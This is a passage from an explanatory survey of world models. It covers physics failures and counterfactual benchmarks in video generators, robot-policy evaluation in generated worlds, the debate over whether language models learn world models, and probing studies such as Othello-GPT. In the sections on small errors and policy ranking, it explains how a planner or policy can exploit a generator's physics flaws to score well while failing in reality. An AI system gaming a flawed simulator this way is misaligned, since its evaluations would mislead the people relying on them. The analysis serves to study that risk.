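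For a ball moving at constant speed, the best generator's average error in speed was 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This was close to the minimum possible, since measuring speeds from perfect videos gives an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the generator's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data didn't reliably reduce it. A medium-sized generator's error was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

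Some of the failures suggest that the generators had learned to match each new scene to the most similar training videos, relying more on colour than on size, speed or shape. Kang and colleagues trained one generator on slow and fast balls, with no speeds in between. When it was given a ball of medium speed, the ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled one of the training examples. Another generator, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square in all 1,400 tests of colour against shape.

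The models did much better when the new scenes combined familiar parts. In another experiment, each video contained four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which fell and collided. People judged whether the generated videos looked physically wrong.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Wrong, familiar combinations | Wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
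| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of videos. Both increased tenfold in the table, so it can't show which mattered more, but extra data didn't help with unfamiliar speeds, which supports their view.

These generators had fewer than 500 million weights and were trained only on cartoons. Commercial systems train on far more video, which leaves fewer gaps between examples. Small gaps also do little harm. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the range of speeds missing from the training videos, the generator handled the missing speeds correctly. The result is more worrying for planning, because a planner tries unusual actions and so tends to leave the range of the training videos.

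### Videos that should differ

Most physics benchmarks for commercial generators score one video at a time. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five rules it obeys: nothing moves without a force, solid objects keep their shape, liquids flow naturally, objects don't pass through each other, and nothing floats. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) describes Physics-IQ, which has 396 real videos of 66 physical situations, including collisions, liquids and magnetism. Zidan and colleagues conclude from such research that generators reproduce patterns that usually accompany physical behaviour, such as things falling, without enforcing physical laws.

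A generated video can follow every physical rule and still show the wrong result of an action. If a generator shows the same gentle stop whether the driver brakes softly or hard, each video looks plausible by itself. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests generators on pairs of videos. Both videos start from the same real image, taken from a car or a robot arm just before something happens, and their prompts differ in one physical detail. In one example, a van drives alongside the car, which either accelerates hard or brakes hard. The prompts don't mention which vehicle ends up in front, so the generator has to predict this.

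The benchmark has 319 pairs. A vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images, judged the results. It agreed with people on 82% of decisions, almost as often as people agreed with each other (84%). The table shows five of the nine generators.

| Generator | Average score, single videos | Average score, pairs | Correct difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
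| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |

The last column is the most informative because the average for pairs includes a check that the background stayed the same, which a generator can pass by producing the same video twice despite the change. Seedance 2.0 has the highest score for single videos but scores well below two other generators on outcomes.

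Generators did best on changes to how hard or how far something moved, producing the correct outcome in 40.4% of pairs. The figure was only 14.2% for changes in surface friction and 7.4% for changes in an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that these differences depend more on how visible each property is than on how difficult the physics is. Many training videos show how fast and slow cars differ, but a heavy block can look exactly like a light one.

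Failures that nobody could detect from a single video, which Cai and colleagues emphasize, were fairly rare. In 314 cases, both videos passed every individual check, including a check that each followed its own prompt. The difference in outcome was correct in about 92% of those cases, compared with an average of about 25% across all nine generators. A strict judge of single videos could therefore have detected most of the failures. The rest are the most dangerous for planning, because nothing in either video would reveal them.

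The benchmark varies actions by changing words such as "gentle" or "maximum-effort", and none of the generators had extra training for the task. A generator trained on motor commands might respond to them more accurately, so the scores don't apply directly to simulators built for robots.

Counterfactual questions about a particular past event are harder still, because a transition function alone generally can't answer them. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this for models trained only on what actually happened, and offers a remedy. Suppose a boat at full power travels 7 metres, and someone asks how far it would have gone at half power in the same current. The method starts from the observed result and adds the difference between two predictions:

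result at half power ≈ observed result + predicted result at half power − predicted result at full power.

If the model predicts 10 metres at full power and 5 at half power, the answer is 7 + 5 − 10 = 2 metres. The observed result already includes the current's effect, so the model doesn't have to predict it. The method works when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, and only over short times. In four simulated environments, it raised the share of variation explained by the predictions from 38–46% to 86–96%. These models predicted codes rather than video, but the method uses only the difference between two predictions, so any error that affects both equally cancels out.

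### Small errors and bad plans

A planner needs to know what its action would really produce, whereas viewers accept any outcome that looks natural. In some of Kang and colleagues' scenes, a ball falls towards a gap almost exactly as wide as the ball. A one-pixel difference determines whether it fits, and a video of it passing through looks as natural as one of it getting stuck. A planner that relied on such videos to get the ball through the gap could easily choose a plan that fails.

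Errors do the most harm when they favour some actions over others. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for lifting a cup and loses 1 for every second it takes. A careful grasp takes four seconds and works 90% of the time, so it is worth 9 − 4 = 5 points. A hasty grasp takes one second and works 40% of the time, so it is worth 4 − 1 = 3. In the generated world, the cup sticks to the fingers even when they close a centimetre too early, an error a viewer would notice only by looking closely at the fingers. Both grasps therefore succeed 95% of the time. The careful grasp appears to be worth 5.5 points and the hasty one 8.5, so the planner chooses the hasty one.

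### Ranking robot policies in generated worlds

The most direct evidence that generated worlds are useful comes from testing robot policies. Tests on real robots are slow, since someone has to reset the objects after every attempt. In a generated world, the policy receives an image and an instruction and outputs a movement, the generator produces the next image, and the cycle repeats. A person or a vision-language model then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures how well such tests work by the correlation

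ρ = Corr( S_real(π), S_wm(π) ),

where S_real is a policy's success rate on real robots, S_wm is its success rate in the generated world, and the calculation covers all the policies π under test. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, up to a shift and a change of scale.

Developers of these generators report high correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six general-purpose policies over 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 with real results. The policies that the generator misranked had almost equal success rates in reality. *OSCAR* (2026) used seven policies and 65 sessions and also found a significant correlation with real results. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953, but with results from a hand-written simulator, not real robots, and its policies were versions of a single policy saved at different stages of training.

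The first two tests were also easier than they sound. The generator received the first image and the sequence of movements that the policy had made in the recorded session. If the cup slipped and the robot reached for it again, the second reach was already in the sequence, which partly revealed what had really happened. In *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026), policies had to react to the generated images, and errors by both the policy and the generator could build up. The correlation was still 0.989, which makes this the strongest of the results.

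With only six policies, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.983 would run from about 0.85 to nearly 1. A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the policies differ widely in quality, whereas developers often want to compare successive versions of the same policy, which may perform similarly.

Generated worlds rank robot policies correctly even though their physics is often wrong. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), three policies did better in the generated worlds than on the real robot because the generators made the tasks too easy. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its generator reproduced a robot arm's movements accurately and objects' responses to touch poorly, but still preserved the ranking of the policies.

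Supporters answer doubts about the generators' physics by arguing that choosing between policies requires only relative accuracy. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time on real robots, and 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in a generated world. The generated rates are 20 to 40 points too high, but they put the policies in the right order, and their correlation with the real rates is exactly 1. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) uses this argument to support generated tests while developers are still improving a policy, even if the success rates don't match.

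The reply holds as long as the errors help all the policies in a similar way. A fourth policy that had learned the hasty grasp might succeed 10% of the time in reality but 90% of the time in a generated world where cups stick to fingers. It would then come first in the generated ranking and last in the real one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a generator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the video.

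Such a policy is unlikely to be among six that other teams trained on real recordings, because none of them could have learned the generator's flaws. A planner, or a policy trained in the generated world, is much more likely to exploit those flaws. The high correlations therefore support using generators to compare existing policies much more than they support using them for planning or training.

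### Driving

Companies also use video generators to simulate driving, including situations too dangerous to test for real. According to the encyclopedia article *Genie (world model)*, Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 and built a specialized model on it to simulate driving. The developers of GAIA-3, another driving model, list evaluating driving policies among its uses.

Relative accuracy is less useful for testing driving software than in a robotics laboratory. A ranking can show that one version of a car's software crashes less often than another, but not whether it crashes rarely enough to be allowed on the road. Judging that requires accurate rates for rare events, and a generator can get these badly wrong while ranking policies correctly. The physical details that matter most in an emergency are also among those that generators handle worst. Whether a car stops in time on a wet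 road depends on friction, and in What-If World, changes in friction produced the correct difference in only about one pair in seven. Generators did nearly as badly on timing. When the prompts changed whether a car accelerated before or after the vehicle in front, the final gap between the two often barely changed.

One way around the problem is to limit what the generator simulates. In a system called OmniDreams, the generator produces only what the car's sensors would pick up, while a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, calculates the traffic and the physics. The car's software reacts to realistic images, and the stopping distance comes from equations that engineers can check.

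## What is disputed about language models

Language models learn by predicting what people wrote, and researchers disagree about whether the models also learn how the world works. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

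Some of the disagreement comes from mixing up explicit and implicit models. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus criticizes language models for operating without the explicit world models of ordinary software, such as a video game's record of where each character is. Language models do lack such a component, but the dispute is about whether training has given them an implicit world model. It involves at least four questions, which can be illustrated with a story in which Ana locks her passport in a drawer and gives Ben the key.

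- Does a language model represent the state of the world that the text describes? Here, the passport is in the drawer, the drawer is locked and Ben has the key.
- Can it predict what an action would change? If Ana pulls the handle, the drawer will stay shut.
- Is its knowledge coherent enough to survive unfamiliar cases? The drawer might have no back, or the story might involve forty drawers and forty keys.
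- Does it use this knowledge when it acts? An assistant might ask Ben for the key because it predicts that the drawer won't open otherwise, or only because stories about locked drawers usually continue that way.

A model could meet the standard for one question but not another, and most of the well-known arguments address only one or two of these questions.

### How much text reveals about the physical world

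Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning have written that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reports a calculation that LeCun often uses to support this claim. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online. At about three bytes per token, that is roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes.

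The two totals are about equal, so quantity alone can't show that text is the poorer source. Bytes are also a crude measure of how much there is to learn. Much of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, while the sentence "ice is slippery" summarizes what many falls would teach. People blind from birth miss nearly all of this visual data and still develop human intelligence, though they also learn from touch, sound and their own movements.

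LeCun's case is stronger when it rests on what people rarely write down, such as how tightly to grip a wet glass. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* adds that many different states fit the same description, so more text may not be enough to tell them apart. For example, "The passport is in the drawer" is true wherever in the drawer it lies. Its exact position matters to a robot reaching for it, but not to an assistant that only has to tell Ana whom to ask.

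The argument is therefore much more convincing for physical skills than for subjects that text describes completely, such as the rules of a game. LeCun accepts a similar distinction. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he thinks predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, but most information about the real world is far less predictable than language. As evidence, he again compared self-driving cars with teenagers learning to drive. But the lack of a fully self-driving car counts against every current method, including explicit world models. His argument also doesn't cover language models trained on images or video as well as text.

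### Accumulating errors

LeCun also argues that generating text one token at a time must fail over long outputs. If each token has some chance of making the answer wrong, the chance that the whole answer is right shrinks exponentially with its length, just as a rollout's chance of being right shrinks with each step.

This assumes that mistakes are permanent. Suppose instead that a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and that once it has gone wrong, it notices and repairs the mistake with probability c at each step. In the long run, it is on course for a share of the time equal to

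c / (c + ε).

With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.2, this is about 95%, however long the output. Without repairs, the chance of still being on course after 500 steps would be under 1%.

Accumulating error is therefore a serious objection only if the model can't find its mistakes or can't undo them. A model that writes a program can run it and read the error message. If it checks its work without outside help, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake, in which case c will be close to zero. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone.

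*Why We Need World Models for AGI* treats correction from feedback as an advantage of world models over language models. But an agent built on a language model also receives feedback, because the results of its actions are added to its input as text. A world model also accumulates errors during a long rollout without new observations, so the important difference is whether a system checks its predictions.

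### Rules of thumb

Mitchell (2025) argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that a language model's success may come from a huge collection of local rules instead of a coherent model. In Part 1, she gives the example of an image classifier that learned to call skin lesions malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions beside one. A large network can store vast numbers of such rules, which together might work in nearly every familiar case but fail in unfamiliar ones. Mitchell suspects that people form more general models partly because they can't remember so many rules.

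However, a collection of local rules can be a world model. The transition table for the slippery corridor is a list of ten rules, one for each position and action, and it predicts perfectly. It fails only when the corridor changes. If someone adds a sixth position, an agent with the old table will still expect moving right from position 5 to leave it there, and will have no entry for position 6. An agent that has learned "each move succeeds 80% of the time unless there is a wall in the way" can use the same rule in the longer corridor.

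Mitchell's argument therefore applies mainly to the third question. A model could use thousands of local rules to represent a situation and predict the effects of ordinary actions, and we could discover this only by testing it on cases the rules don't cover. She also accepts that people probably use a mixture of rules of thumb and more abstract models, so finding some rules of thumb in a network doesn't show that it lacks abstract models.

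In February 2025, Mitchell concluded that there was still no strong evidence that language models have abstract world models. Quanta Magazine took a similar view later that year. Both assessed older models, so their conclusions need to be tested again on current ones.

### Form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as marks on a page, has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

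The best-known illustration in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) involves two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

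Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, their conclusion doesn't rule out a world model. Suppose someone receives a long record of the corridor, written as "3 R 4, 4 R 4, 4 L 3" and so on, with no explanation. They could count how often "3 R" leads to "4", recover the whole transition table, and plan a route from "1" to "5" without learning that the numbers are positions. If they only had to send back "R" or "L", they would choose as well as someone who knew what the symbols meant. But they couldn't use the table to control a robot, because they couldn't tell from its camera when it was at "3". Form alone can therefore be enough to learn how described states change, but not to connect the descriptions to the world.

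The claim that the octopus would fail to help with the bear is partly a prediction about unfamiliar cases, and it depends on what the earlier messages contained. If the islanders had often discussed sharpening sticks and frightening off animals, the octopus could have combined those conversations into good advice.

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, responds to a related objection by arguing that text does give a model evidence of what writers intend. Intentions affect what people write, so a model can predict text better by inferring them. For example, someone who complains at length about a broken kettle will probably ask for a refund. Andreas acknowledges that language models often get such inferences wrong, and suggests that this explains many of their poor outputs. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from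 data that contain more than form, such as programs with tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. A lot of code online comes with such tests.

### Modelling what produced the text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument for the other side in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel while he was OpenAI's chief scientist. He argued that a model can't predict the next token well unless it understands "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He reasoned that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas determine what they write, so a model that compresses the statistics of their writing has to capture those causes. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a physics professor who thinks silently about a student's question before answering. It argues that a model has to work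 out what the professor would conclude to predict a new answer accurately.

This is a good reason to expect training to produce some knowledge of the world, but it has two gaps. One is that a model can have low average error and still fail seriously. Suppose that only one token in a thousand depends on knowing who has the key to a drawer, and that a model which doesn't keep track of the key guesses between two equally likely people. Each guess adds one bit of error, so the model's average error is only 0.001 bits per token higher than if it had always known who had the key. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point to models that predict the next step of a taxi route almost perfectly without having learned a coherent street map.

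The other gap remains even if the predictions are perfect, because different causes can produce the same data. In the earlier hospital example, a model could perfectly predict the ward's records but not whether a fever-suppressing drug would reduce infections. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) makes a similar point with astronomy. Johannes Kepler's laws predicted where the planets would appear, but extending the same principles to cannonballs and tides required Isaac Newton's law of gravitation.

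Text has an advantage over the ward's records because people also write down experiments and explanations. A model can learn from a textbook that the drug hides the fever without curing the infection, and it can do so without giving anyone the drug. Training on passive text can therefore teach a model about interventions if somebody carried them out and described them correctly.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the training task doesn't determine the mechanism a network uses to do it. The task alone therefore supports neither critics who dismiss a language model as "just" predicting tokens nor supporters of Sutskever who infer that it has a world model.

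### Maps, orreries and simulators

*Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) starts from an argument much like Sutskever's. To continue a story reliably, a writer has to work out the state of its world, consider how that state could change, and describe the result. In one test story, Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, continued with "He will get a top" and had Janet offer to buy it. The continuation was fluent and on topic but ignored Penny's objection.

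Andreas calls this method "maybe the only way" to generate text very reliably, but treats this as a hypothesis to test. He also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between tracking words and tracking the world. A program that stores "empty" as the last verb applied to a particular beaker already has some information about the beaker.

He therefore suggests asking which questions a model can answer, and illustrates this with three models of the solar system. One is an orrery, a clockwork model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits.

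| Model | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Is Saturn farther from the Sun than Mercury? | Where will Saturn be in three weeks? |
| Orrery | When will the planets next line up? | What if Earth and Mars swapped places? |
| Physics simulator | What if Earth and Mars swapped places? | Anything that depends on details it leaves out |

A map represents a state of the world, and an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, predicts later states. Neither can predict the effects of actions, because a map is static and a user can only turn an orrery's crank. A world model in the sense used here must predict those effects, though it needn't be as general as a physics simulator. In 2024, Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate ordinary text, and higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps.

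The scale helps show that the two sides are addressing different questions. Evidence that a language model contains a map, such as the relative positions of cities, supports a yes to the first question but does little to answer the second.

### Training on actions and consequences

Arguments about training on text alone apply less and less to the models people use, because developers now follow the initial training on general text with training in which models run programs, search the web and click on pages. The models therefore encounter the results of their own actions.

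Zhu explains how next-token prediction can learn from such records. If a record lists a goal, an observation, an action and the next observation, then the probability of the last two splits into two parts:

P(a, o′ | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × P(o′ | h, a, g),

where h is the history so far, g the goal, a the action and o′ the next observation. Predicting the tokens that describe the action trains a policy. Predicting the tokens that describe what happened next trains a world model. One network can learn both with the same objective.

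Records of a model's own actions also help it distinguish what an action causes from what usually accompanies it. A driver who brakes may have seen a child whom the camera missed, and the author of a text often knows things that aren't on the page. But when a model chooses an action based only on the text it is given, and the record keeps all of that text, no hidden knowledge can have influenced the choice, so what happens next is fair evidence of the action's effect.

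The weakness of this argument is that much of the later training doesn't require predictions. In *Agentic World Models*, Wolfe notes that most language agents learn from a single reward for each attempt, based on whether it succeeded. Such training rewards good actions, and the agent may or may not learn to predict their results. The alternative is to train language models directly to predict the next state, which in *From Word to World* gave them coherent models of several text-based environments.

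### Using knowledge to choose

LeCun's claim that language-model agents can't imagine the effects of their actions concerns the fourth question. A transformer performs a fixed number of operations to produce each token, which limits how much it can work out before it answers. But it can write down intermediate results and continue from them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that an idealized transformer can carry out any computation of t steps if it can write t tokens before answering. A language model could therefore describe several possible actions, predict the result of each in words and pick the best, which is planning in the ordinary sense.

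The proof shows only that this is possible. Nwadike and colleagues stress that a correct answer doesn't reveal how a model reached it, since the model may have memorized the answer or relied on a familiar association. A written plan isn't conclusive either, because the model might have chosen the same action without the plan. The test is to change a prediction and see whether the model's choice of action changes too.

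The arguments on both sides thus lead to claims that experiments can check.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Text says too little about the physical world | Errors about physical actions persist however much text a model trains on | A text-only model predicts unfamiliar physical actions as well as one trained on video |
| Errors inevitably accumulate | Success collapses on long tasks even when the model can check its work | Success holds up because the model finds and repairs its mistakes |
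| Success comes from local rules | Small changes that leave the task equally hard cause sharp failures | The model handles new sizes, layouts and rules without more training |
| Form alone can't teach how the world changes | A text-only model fails whenever a described situation is new | It correctly predicts new combinations of actions and states |
| Good prediction requires modelling causes | As predictions improve, so do answers about interventions absent from the training text | Predictions become nearly perfect while those answers stay poor |
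| Language models choose by predicting results | Altering a predicted result, in the written steps or inside the network, changes the action to match | The action stays the same whatever the model predicts |

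## What probes and interventions find inside trained networks

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of unlabeled numbers, called its activity. Researchers use probes to find out what the activity represents, then alter it in interventions to find out whether the network uses that information.

### Training a probe and testing what it finds

Suppose a network reads records of moves in a corridor without a slippery floor, and a researcher wants to know whether it tracks the agent's position. The researcher runs the network on thousands of records and saves one layer's activity and the agent's true position for each. The researcher then trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the position from the activity, while keeping the network's weights fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each position with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activity and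 picks the position with the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on new records.

A high score doesn't prove that the network worked out the position. If the layer merely held a copy of the moves, a powerful probe could count them and work out the position itself. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by checking how well it does on an untrained network or on the raw input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a measure:

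share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor for a probe's score is the score achievable from simple features of the input without the network, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input. If the floor is 0.8 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.9 has recovered only half of what the network could have added.

The other problem is that the network may never use what the probe reads. Suppose two numbers in a layer both equal the agent's position, but later layers use only the first. A probe could read the position from either. If a researcher changes the first number from 3 to 4, the network predicts what would follow from position 4. Changing the second number has no effect. An intervention like this shows whether the network's output depends on a representation. But a crude edit can disrupt a network for unrelated reasons, so a good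 test checks that the output changes in the way the edit implies, or compares the edit's effect with that of random edits of the same size.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this type uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

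In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as "C5, E6", and its task was to predict the next one. The training data didn't state that there was a board, that C5 is next to C4, or that discs change colour. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, they trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. This copy's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

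They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about half the time. The table shows the lowest error rate across all layers for linear probes and for slightly more powerful nonlinear ones.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

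The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, so it couldn't have been working out the whole board from the moves by itself.

To find out whether the network used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited that representation. In 1,000 positions, they adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed a change to a single square. Such a change can alter which moves are legal. For example, if part of a row reads black, white, empty, Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row. Later layers partly undid the edit, so the researchers repeated it at several layers in a row. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The predictions averaged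 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit.

Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized the right moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it represents the board and uses that representation to predict legal moves.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

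The linear probe's failure was puzzling, because a simple representation should be easier for later layers to use. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. When they labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

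The labels matter so much because a linear probe can't work out a disc's color from who owns it and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe with only these two numbers computes a score am + bt + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. But the scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of weights works. The nonlinear probe could combine ownership with whose turn it was, so it had been doing a small part of the computation itself.

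Editing also became simpler, because adding the probe's weights for "mine" to the network's activity was enough to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. These edits left 0.10 errors per position.

Garg's measure confirms that a linear probe's success depends on how the discs are labelled. A program that records who placed each disc but ignores every colour change gets 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white scores lower, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92% of the gap between 80% and a perfect score.

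### A board built from local rules

Critics can accept these findings and still doubt that the network has anything like the rules of Othello. A person following a game updates the board after each move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer can't repeat a step in this way, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. It has to work out the board differently, and one obvious possibility is that it applies many small rules in parallel.

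*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which other researchers had found in a single unit of the network in 2024. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent of the player about to move. This is often right, but the rule doesn't take the colours of the discs into account. If A4 was legal because it trapped discs in its column, the row may not have changed, and other units have to correct the mistake. The rule also applies only to these particular squares, so it doesn't cover the same pattern one row down.

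Singh and colleagues searched for more of these rules by fitting each unit with a decision tree, using at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The trees accurately described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. The researchers then silenced the units that responded to one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. The move's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when only that pattern made it legal, compared with 3.1 points when only a different pattern made it legal. In about seven cases out of ten, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of recognizing that the move is legal.

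Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, a shortcut such as checking what surrounds an empty square may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

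Other recent work supports the claim that networks learn the board itself. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games at once. One pair combined ordinary Othello with a version in which every square had a different name. The network's representations of the two boards looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is identical. A rotation, which preserves the relations within a representation, raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network had apparently learned the same board structure for both games, despite the different names.

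These findings are compatible, because a network can use many local rules to work out one board. The edits show that the board affects the predicted moves, and the decision trees help to explain how the network gets from the board to those moves. Mitchell's worry about rules of thumb applies to unfamiliar games, where the rules may no longer correct each other. A high probe score on ordinary games can't rule that out, so researchers have to test how the network behaves in unfamiliar ones.

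### From the present board to the next one

A representation of the board covers only the present state, and many different transition functions can share the same states. In one of the Othello variants Chawla and colleagues used, a move changes the colour of at most the two outermost discs in a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear. The same moves therefore lead to different boards, yet the network represented the boards of both games in much the same way. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the boards of either variant almost as well as a probe trained on that variant. Someone who knew only how the network represents a board couldn't tell which game's rules it had learned.

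In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say a network has a world model only if a simple function can read the state from the network's activity and no equally simple function can read it from the input. For a causal world model, the network must also use that representation of the state. They leave predicting the effects of actions to future work.

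Othello-GPT provides some evidence about transitions. An observer can recover what a move does, at least in ordinary games, by adding it to the record, running the network again and reading the new board with a probe. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents which discs have just changed colour, and that editing this information affects its next prediction. But in both cases the move is already in the input, and these experiments don't show that the network works out the board a move would produce before it receives that move. Its task doesn't require this, since it only has to list legal moves and never has to choose a good one.

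*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) looked for the rules more directly, by giving the network illegal moves. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped nothing or belonged to the wrong player. The researchers also measured how far the activity shifted from one move to the next. This measure ranked a legal and an illegal move correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activity therefore reflects whether a move is legal, which is much less information than what a legal move does. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses this information.

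### Places and dates in language models

Othello-GPT was trained only on moves, but a language model is trained on text about many subjects, so researchers have to decide what to look for. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of places, people and works to Llama-2, a language model from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict locations and dates. The probes did well, and many people took this as evidence that the model had learned a map of the world.

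Garg later checked how much of this a program could learn from spelling alone, since names such as "Iowa's Dallas County" contain obvious clues. The table shows the share of the variation in locations or dates that each method explained, where 1 is perfect. It also shows how much of the remaining gap the probes recovered.

| Target | Spelling alone | Probe on the largest Llama-2 | Share recovered |
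|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Works of entertainment | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |

The model evidently encodes more about world geography than can be inferred from the names, but the New York scores are not evidence that it encodes a map of the city. Even finding a perfect map would settle only the first of the four questions about language models.

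### Structures learned within a prompt

A model could learn maps of the world directly from its training data. A harder test is whether it can represent a world first introduced in its prompt and then use that representation.

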